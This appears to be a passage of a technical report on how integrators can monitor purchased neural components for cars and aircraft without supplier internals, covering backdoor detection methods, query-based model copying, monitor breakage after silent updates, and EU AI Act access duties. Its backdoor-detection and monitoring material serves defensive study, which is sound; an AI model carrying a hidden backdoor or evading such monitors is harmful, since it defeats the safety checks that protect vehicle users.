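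At the threshold where the two error rates are equal, STEP missed 4.5% of triggers and flagged 4.5% of harmless recordings. At that rate, a voice-controlled car would flag about 45 of every 1,000 ordinary commands. Results were weaker for two simpler command-recognition networks, with AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.92. Wang and colleagues leave open how STEP would perform against an attacker who knows how it works. They also tested only speech. A steering network outputs an angle instead of a label, so an integrator would first have to decide how large a change in angle counts as a different answer.

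#### Inspecting the component before use

*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) checks the component itself for a backdoor before it enters service. The method needs an image classifier that returns probabilities, about 32 clean images, and a list of general trigger types, such as a small patch or a colour filter. For each type, it searches for a pattern that makes the classifier assign the clean images to one class. If a pattern does this for nearly all the images, the component probably has a backdoor.

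The share of images that change class is a poor guide for the search, because a slightly better pattern often changes no additional labels. DeBackdoor therefore gives each image a gradual score:

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ · d))

Here d is the probability of the suspected target class minus that of its strongest rival, and λ controls how sharply the score rises with d. With λ = 10, the score is 0.38 when the target class has a probability of 0.45 and its rival 0.50. If the next pattern changes these probabilities to 0.48 and 0.49, the score rises to 0.48, although the label does not change. The search usually keeps improvements and occasionally accepts a worse pattern to avoid getting stuck early.

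DeBackdoor separated clean from backdoored models perfectly in most tests. It also beat several methods with access to weights or to collections of other models. Popovic and colleagues attribute this to the other methods' assumptions about triggers, which are often wrong, and do not conclude that such access is useless.

DeBackdoor's weakest results, which matter to a carmaker, were on traffic-sign classifiers with a backdoor that affected only one kind of sign. It found 76% of blended triggers and 74% of filter triggers. Some of its perfect AUROCs may also be hard to reproduce in practice. For one subtle type of trigger, backdoored traffic-sign models scored 59% on average and clean ones 10%, which made the two groups easy to separate. But the usual alarm threshold of 95% would miss many of the backdoored models, and an integrator with a single purchased model has no clean models to help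 set a better one.

The search takes roughly 10,000 steps and about a minute per class on one graphics card. It can miss a trigger that resembles nothing on its list. It can also flag an honest supplier's watermark, a secret pattern that proves who owns the model, because a watermark may work the same way as a backdoor. Some clean models also look suspicious, because a large enough patch can turn one handwritten digit into another.

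Inspection is much easier if the integrator can query a classifier's final layers separately, which counts as white-box access under the strict definition. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that sends random numbers directly into these layers and checks whether one class receives unusually strong responses. The method needs no images or list of triggers and takes about 13 milliseconds per model. It found 99% of more than 6,000 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.1% of clean ones. If one in 1,000 purchased models had a backdoor, it would still wrongly flag about 21 clean models for each backdoored one.

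Backdoor detection probably works less well in service than in published tests. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% used one of two collections of very small images. Hardly any tested an attacker who knew the defence, and selected defences did substantially worse when the reviewers repeated the tests on harder data. Most defences also need a set of clean examples that the defender can trust. In the scenario Popovic and colleagues describe, the clean images come with the suspect model, so an integrator that doubts its supplier should collect its own.

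## Why integrators lack access and whether it can be supplied

An integrator without the supplier's data and internals needs recordings, queries and simulator time. Much of this work would be unnecessary if the supplier shared what it already has, but there is little documentation of how often suppliers refuse. Sharifi and colleagues write that integrators often lack access because other companies develop many learned components, but they give no figures. Wider research on monitoring doesn't help much either. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 academic publications and 36 blogs, white papers and similar texts, and found that this literature often overlooks the challenges practitioners face.

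### What practitioners report

Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, interviewed ten people who work on machine learning for critical systems. Eight worked at five companies, including a carmaker, a developer of automated driving and a telecommunications company, and two were academics who had worked in industry. Each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes and used open questions. Two of the researchers sorted the answers into themes and discussed them in a workshop with 13 people from industry and academia. To reduce bias, the other two researchers then matched the statements to the themes.

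Four interviewees reported that they had only black-box access to the model and could not see its inner states, so they had no insight into how it fails. One of them, who develops and tests functions for automated driving, could not tell whether a mistake came from classification, planning or execution. This interviewee explained the lack of access by saying "we have a supplier and they don't want to tell us".

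These interviews show that the problem exists in industry, but not how common it is. The ten people were not a random sample, because contacts at the companies suggested whom to interview. Even with a random sample of that size, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 12% to 74%. The other six may have had access, or may not have mentioned the subject. Heyn and colleagues quote only one person who blames a supplier.

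That person also described neural networks as black boxes in themselves, because nobody knows why they behave as they do. Access to the weights would not solve this problem, but activation boxes and probes need only the network's activations, not an explanation of its behaviour.

Researchers face similar refusals. Sharifi and colleagues used TinyTaxiNet because they "were not granted access" to Boeing's TaxiNet. As far as they knew, TinyTaxiNet was the only open-source network for the task. It has fewer layers and takes smaller inputs than TaxiNet, and its frequent violations make it a poor stand-in for a commercial component.

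Torfah and colleagues, who worked with Boeing, were able to test the original TaxiNet, so access seems to depend partly on the relationship with the supplier. An integrator is better placed than most researchers to get access, because it pays for the component and can make access a condition of purchase.

### Reasons for withholding access

The most obvious reason suppliers withhold access is to protect trade secrets. A supplier may have spent years collecting and labelling images, and anyone with the trained weights can run the network without paying for that work. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies, and that there are probably many similar cases. Each integrator's copy of the weights gives thieves another target. Activations are less sensitive because nobody can run the network with them, although a large collection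 would help someone train an imitation.

Suppliers may also withhold detailed outputs because they make a component easier to copy. Suppose a simple classifier with 25 inputs calculates its probability as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b))),

where x stands for the inputs and w and b are the secret weights and constant. Each exact probability gives one linear equation,

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w · x + b.

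If a logistic regression model with 25 weights and one constant returns its probability p, 26 well-chosen queries are enough to recover the whole model. A label gives much less information, because it shows only whether p is above or below one half. Deep networks are much harder to copy exactly, but an inexact copy can still be commercially useful.

Hiding a model's output probabilities slows copying but does not prevent it. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which attackers reconstructed or approximated models through repeated queries, even when the interface returned only the predicted class. Honest integrators, however, immediately lose the simplest monitor, the maximum softmax probability. Limiting the number of queries would hinder copying more directly, but it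 can also hinder testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists very low query limits among the practical obstacles for outside evaluators.

Training data raise separate problems of privacy and licensing. Recordings of public roads show faces and number plates, which can count as personal data under European law, and the supplier may have licensed some images on terms that forbid passing them on. Even a willing supplier could therefore be unable to share the images SelfOracle needs. Neither problem should prevent it from providing activations, because the component calculates them from the integrator's own images.

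Finally, some components run only on the supplier's computers, and the integrator reaches them through a remote interface. *Adapting in the Dark* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studies image classifiers of this kind. The user sends an image and receives a probability for each class, but does not know the architecture, weights or training data. Every query also costs money and takes time.

### What interfaces return

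One classifier in that study is a commercial service from Clarifai. Its probabilities are enough to compute the softmax maximum or the average gap between logits, but not to compute the energy score or run methods that need activations or gradients.

An integrator probably cannot get useful gradients by substituting a public network for the purchased one. Zhang and colleagues compared how the uncertainty of different networks responds to changes in the image, and found a similarity between their gradients of about 0.0006, effectively zero. This evidence is indirect, because ThirdEye uses gradients of a steering angle rather than of uncertainty, but it suggests that attention maps from a substitute network would reveal little about the purchased one.

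Learning from queries alone is possible but expensive. A standard method for adapting a classifier to unfamiliar conditions needs 28 queries per image, or 280 a second for a camera that takes ten images a second. Zhang and colleagues reduced this to one query per image by using a small local network to learn how to alter the images before sending them. On the Clarifai service, their method raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points for about $0.40, while the query-based method cost over $100 for a comparable gain.

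Some interfaces return only a label or a word. With certain language models, an integrator can still find out whether a hidden probability exceeds a chosen value. Plaud and colleagues use a setting called logit bias, which adds a number to the logit of a particular word before the model chooses its answer. If the only possible answers are yes and no, the probability p of "yes" is at least t exactly when

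z_yes − z_no ≥ ln(t / (1 − t)).

For t = 0.9, the right-hand side is about 2.2, so the integrator subtracts 2.2 from the logit for "yes" and asks the question again. If the original logits for "yes" and "no" were 5 and 2, the probability of "yes" was 0.95. The logits are now 2.8 and 2, and the model still answers "yes". If the original logits were 3 and 2, the probability of "yes" was 0.73. The logits are now 0.8 and 2, and the answer changes to "no".

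Plaud and colleagues use these queries to evaluate and adjust a model's probabilities, and a monitor needs the same information to decide whether to raise an alarm. The integrator would need one query to get the answer and another to check the model's confidence in it. The method works only if the interface offers the setting and restricts the model to two answers. The researchers tested it on open models whose probabilities they hid, not on a commercial service.

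The restriction also makes evaluation less efficient. Plaud and colleagues estimate how far a model's probabilities differ from the true frequencies. By the rates in their analysis, halving the typical error of this estimate takes about 8 times as many examples if the evaluator can see the probabilities, and 32 times as many if each example gives only one yes-or-no comparison.

### When the component changes without notice

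A monitor can stop working properly after an update even if the component's answers stay the same. Suppose a classifier's largest logit averages 4 on ordinary inputs and 1.5 on inputs that lead to failures, and is normally distributed in each group with a standard deviation of 1. An alarm that goes off below 1.67 then flags 1% of ordinary inputs. If an update multiplies every logit by the same positive number, the order of the classes doesn't change, so the component gives the same answers.

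| Version of the component | Ordinary inputs flagged | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1% | 57% |
| All logits 30% smaller | 5.4% | 81% |
| All logits 30% larger | 0.3% | 42% |

The integrator would soon notice five times as many false alarms. The last case is more dangerous because the monitor misses more failures while appearing to have improved. A test of the component's accuracy would not reveal either change. Real updates usually change the component's answers too, and then the thresholds may be wrong in less predictable ways.

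*Frontier AI Auditing* reports that providers of large AI models sometimes update a model while outsiders are evaluating it, which invalidates the earlier results. When their computers are overloaded, some providers also switch users, without telling them, to a weaker model or to a compressed version that stores its numbers less precisely. Outsiders have limited means of verifying such changes.

An integrator can detect many of these changes by regularly sending the same set of inputs and comparing the outputs with stored ones. The stampr-AI project similarly checks remote models for changes in their "fingerprints". If the interface returns only labels, the integrator may need many inputs close to a decision boundary, because the labels of clear cases rarely change. In the example above, no set of labels would be enough to detect the change.

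A component installed in a vehicle is easier to control, since the integrator can usually test an update before installing it. The integrator still needs the supplier to announce the update and keep the old version available until the monitor has been recalibrated.

### Whether suppliers should share more

Heyn and colleagues recommend avoiding restrictive protection of intellectual property. Engineers normally analyse safety by dividing a system into parts and tracing how a fault in one part leads to a failure of the whole. They cannot do this for a component they cannot inspect. A confidence score is also hard to interpret if nobody can relate it to the component's performance. Heyn and colleagues inferred these causal links from the wording of the interviews and did not test whether more access led to better monitors.

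*Frontier AI Auditing* adds that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict conditions. The comparison is only partly convincing for integrators, because an auditor normally has no competing product, while a carmaker may be developing its own perception network and could benefit from seeing the supplier's.

Suppliers can also question whether integrators need internals at all. The driving audit by Advani and colleagues supports them, so integrators have good reason to request detailed outputs first. But the audit left out faulty networks, where ThirdEye did best, and an integrator without access to internals cannot easily rule out a fault in the component.

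Sharing also affects who is responsible for safety. Interviewees told Heyn and colleagues that companies often rely on a conventional monitor because existing safety standards do not suit machine learning. One interviewee objected that safety should come from the model and the monitor together. Heyn and colleagues recommend setting safety requirements for both, which could allow a simpler and faster monitor. The supplier of a purchased component would then have to commit to requirements on the model and show that it meets them.

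### What each remedy makes possible

Documentation is the easiest remedy for a supplier to offer. If the supplier documents that the training data include snow but no darkness, the integrator can prohibit taxiing at night and concentrate its simulations on the conditions the data cover poorly. The description has to be precise to be useful. One interviewee had been required to collect data in "varying weather conditions" and did not know what this meant. Another wanted to know how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. Even detailed documentation cannot replace the images needed to train SelfOracle's autoencoder.

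**A calibrated uncertainty output** gives the integrator a number with a clear meaning. If the component reports a confidence of 0.9 on many inputs, it should be right on about 90% of them. A common way to achieve this is temperature scaling, which for two classes replaces a probability p with

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−α · ln(p / (1 − p)))).

The supplier or integrator chooses α to fit examples with known answers. With α = 0.5, an overconfident 0.99 becomes 0.91 and 0.9 becomes 0.75. The order of the inputs stays the same, so the monitor's AUROC does not change. Calibration makes it easier to choose a threshold, but the monitor separates failures from successes no better than before.

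An integrator with labelled examples can do this calibration itself. In the experiments by Plaud and colleagues, a single yes-or-no comparison per example gave more than 98% of the improvement possible with visible probabilities. A supplier's calibration may also be wrong for the integrator's conditions. The original probabilities are therefore more useful to the integrator than a calibrated score alone, and the output of an ensemble is more useful still.

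**A monitor shipped with the component** lets the integrator benefit from data and internals it never sees. The supplier could train SelfOracle's autoencoder on its own images, or build activation boxes and check activations against them inside the component. The monitor should return a continuous score, because the supplier does not know how close the vehicle is to violating a safety requirement or how many false alarms the integrator can tolerate. The integrator can then set a threshold from its own runs or combine the score with a forecast of the safety metric.

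Such a monitor has to fit into the vehicle's computer. The automated-driving engineer in the interviews wanted monitors to use little memory and computation, and suggested running them on a separate device. A functional safety manager said that if the monitor has to meet a higher safety standard than the network, engineers must ensure that a fault in the network cannot disrupt it, for example by protecting the monitor's memory. This is harder if both are part of the same sealed product. The integrator also has to trust the supplier, since a dishonest one could design the monitor to ignore a backdoor.

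**Monitoring on the supplier's side** suits components that already run remotely. The supplier can use activations without releasing them and update the monitor together with the model. A supplier could, for example, run the activation probe that Alfano and colleagues tested on a language model. In a vehicle, the monitor would stop working whenever the connection failed, and the supplier would receive a continuous stream of the integrator's camera images. The supplier would also need the vehicle's state to predict safety violations instead of mispredictions.

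**Supervised access** lets outsiders examine the supplier's component without taking its secrets away. They might work in a clean room, an isolated environment that prevents them from copying data. *Frontier AI Auditing* also suggests giving the most sensitive information only to a few people, on the supplier's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An integrator could use such a visit to test whether activations improve its monitor before negotiating for permanent access. If the integrator competes with the supplier, an independent auditor could run the test and report only the result.

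Current practice falls well short of this. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, most outside evaluators of leading AI models get only black-box access, while access to internals is highly limited and access to training data is rare at best. The lowest of the four assurance levels it describes takes a few weeks to a few months and uses a model's outputs, logits and limited documentation. Evaluators have carried out early pilots at this level. Full access to internals begins at the third level, which involves several years of continuous oversight and is not yet feasible. The report covers general-purpose AI, so arrangements for a small perception network could be considerably simpler.

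An inspection cannot provide activations while the vehicle is moving. Its findings may also become invalid after an update, so *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that audit results state the conditions under which they hold and expire automatically when those conditions change. An integrator could apply the same rule to a supplier's test results.

| Remedy | What it makes possible | What is still missing |
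|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Operating limits and better-chosen simulations | Images and internal values |
| Calibrated uncertainty output | Alarms based on confidence | Activations and gradients |
| Shipped monitor | SelfOracle, activation boxes, ThirdEye or an ensemble, built by the supplier | The integrator's own choice of method |
| Supplier-side monitoring | The same methods for a remote component | Independence from the supplier and the connection |
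| Supervised access | Testing and comparing any method the supplier permits | Internal values during operation |
| Permanent access to activations | Activation boxes and probes built by the integrator | Gradients, weights and training images |

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a right of access. Article 25(4) covers high-risk AI systems, the category with the strictest safety requirements. It requires the supplier of a component and the company responsible for the whole system to specify, in a written agreement, the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that company needs to comply with the Act.

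"Technical access" could include activations or a supervised inspection, but the Act does not list either as a minimum. A recital adds that suppliers should not have to compromise their intellectual property or trade secrets. An integrator could argue that it needs activations to monitor the component properly, and the supplier could reply that a black-box monitor is enough.

The EU has also postponed the high-risk requirements. The National Law Review reports that an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products. The delay is partly meant to let companies obtain the necessary standards and guidelines first. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026)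 likewise gives 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect.

Cars and aircraft mostly fall outside the supplier duty. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act applies only a few of its articles directly to road vehicles and listed aviation products. When the European Commission writes sector rules for these products, it must take into account the Act's technical requirements in Articles 8 to 15, which do not include the duty to agree on access. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm summary, notes that the 2026 amendment also changes the EU's aviation and machinery regulations. Integrators in those industries therefore need to check their own sector's rules as well as the Act.

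The Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models, have applied since August 2025. Article 53 requires the provider to give documentation to companies that build the model into their own systems. The documentation covers the model's architecture and number of parameters, the format of its inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of its training data. The provider need not share the data, weights or activations themselves. Many open-source models are exempt, but anyone can download their weights. A network that only estimates an aircraft's position on a runway is not a general-purpose model, so Article 53 does not entitle its buyer to any documentation.

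ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard mentioned earlier, applies to road vehicles. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals specifically with the safety of AI in vehicles and includes guidance on datasets. Before it was published, one of Heyn and colleagues' interviewees had complained that an older standard, ISO 26262, did not ensure that training data were representative. ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 help a carmaker decide what evidence to request, but they are voluntary and do not by themselves give a buyer the right to a supplier's data or internals.

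European aviation guidance works similarly. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks the company seeking approval for evidence about the training data, the learning process and the tests of the resulting model. This gives an integrator a strong argument in negotiations, because it may be unable to get approval without the supplier's cooperation. But the supplier could satisfy the guidance with documents, or by showing the evidence directly to the agency, without giving the integrator access to activations in flight.

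| Rule or guidance | Training data | Internals | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, suppliers of components for high-risk systems | Only if the agreement includes them | Only if the agreement includes them | As the agreement specifies |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | A description | A description | Yes |
| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Only by contract | Only by contract | By contract |
| European aviation guidance | Evidence for the agency | Evidence for the agency | Evidence for the agency |

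For a car or aircraft, access therefore depends mainly on the purchase contract. The integrator has the most influence before it signs, when it can still choose another supplier. It could ask for output probabilities or an uncertainty score, advance notice of every update, and continued access to the old version during recalibration. It could also ask for the right to test the internals under supervision, and for permanent access to activations if the test shows a worthwhile improvement in detection.
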